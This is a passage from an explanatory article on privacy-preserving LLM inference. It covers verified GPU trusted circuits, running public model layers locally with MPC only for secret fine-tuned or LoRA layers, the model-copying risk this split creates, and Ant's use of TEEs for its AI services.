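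The earlier version assumed semi-honest servers. In the new version, the circuit also attaches tags to its numbers and checks what the GPU sends back. It locks a copy of the GPU's result before choosing a random test, so the operator can't adjust the result to pass. BERT-Base takes 3.8 seconds with these checks, 2.7 times as long as without them. A comparable system with a dealer takes 43.9 seconds, but 37.6 of those are spent delivering keys. Excluding that delivery time, the new design is only 1.6 times as fast as the dealer system. The times come from a performance model, not a manufactured chip, and only a GPU maker could build the circuit into its product.

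Xue and colleagues write that trust in their design is "relocated, not removed". Both circuits know the random masks, so an attacker who breaks either one can unmask the data. Like Intel and AMD, they exclude physical attacks. They also found that secret sharing contributes almost nothing to the steps inside the circuits. Computing those steps on readable numbers was just as private under their assumptions and took 3.82 seconds instead of 3.83. The hospital would therefore be little better protected against an attack like TEE.fail than with one confidential GPU.

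### Secret layers on top of a public model

Many companies start with an open model and train it further on private data. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits this extra training to the last layers, so the earlier layers stay the same as the public model's. A client such as a hospital runs the earlier layers on its own machine, splits the resulting numbers into random pieces, and uses MPC only for the remaining layers. If the company retrains a quarter of the layers, MPC needs about a quarter of the computation and communication it would need for the whole model.

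The public layers have to come first. Once a secret weight has affected the intermediate values, showing them to anyone could reveal something about that weight or the prompt, so every later comparison and softmax must stay under MPC, even in a layer whose weights are public. The hospital also has to run the public layers itself, because a rented server would have to see the prompt in readable form.

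Rathee and colleagues further reduce the work inside the secret layers with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it. The original matrix is public, so the servers can multiply secret numbers by it without exchanging messages. With a 3,200 × 3,200 matrix and thin matrices 64 numbers wide, only 409,600 weights are secret instead of 10.24 million, so 25 times fewer multiplications require messages.

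Together with a change to the attention part, these methods made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast, and the models typically kept more than 90% of their performance at writing code, chatting and translating. But Rathee and colleagues estimated that the fastest protocol of the time would need about 6.5 minutes to produce the first token from a 7-billion-weight model with a 1,024-token prompt. Even an 11-fold speed-up would leave a long wait of about 35 seconds.

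The design reveals which open model the company used and all the weights it left unchanged. To read the hospital's notes or the secret layers, an attacker must still defeat the MPC, which in a three-server setup means controlling two servers. But the secret layers may be easier for a customer to copy. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar split to images and sound using homomorphic encryption, explains why. Someone who knows exactly which numbers enter the secret part only has to learn what that part does with them, which is simpler than learning how the whole model behaves.

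Wei and colleagues propose using outputs from several levels of the model's public part instead of only its last output. In their tests, the public part then gave attackers no significant advantage. Rathee and colleagues' design passes on the output of a single layer, the arrangement Wei and colleagues warn about. The design also doesn't help a developer such as Anthropic, whose whole model is secret.

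### What Ant uses for its own models

None of the published deployments of these combinations runs a language model. Ant is the most informative example because its researchers built PUMA and its engineers put MPC inside TEEs. It uses TECC for comparing lists, data analysis and smaller machine-learning models. Intel (2024) reports that Ant's financial AI services use TDX machines at Alibaba Cloud, where the TEE protects the weights and users' data without secret sharing. Ant has also developed a system for large models that turns ordinary GPUs into TEEs, which its engineer Xu Jimin presented in DataFunSummit's *How HyperGPU Unlocks Secure GPU Power for Large AI Models*.
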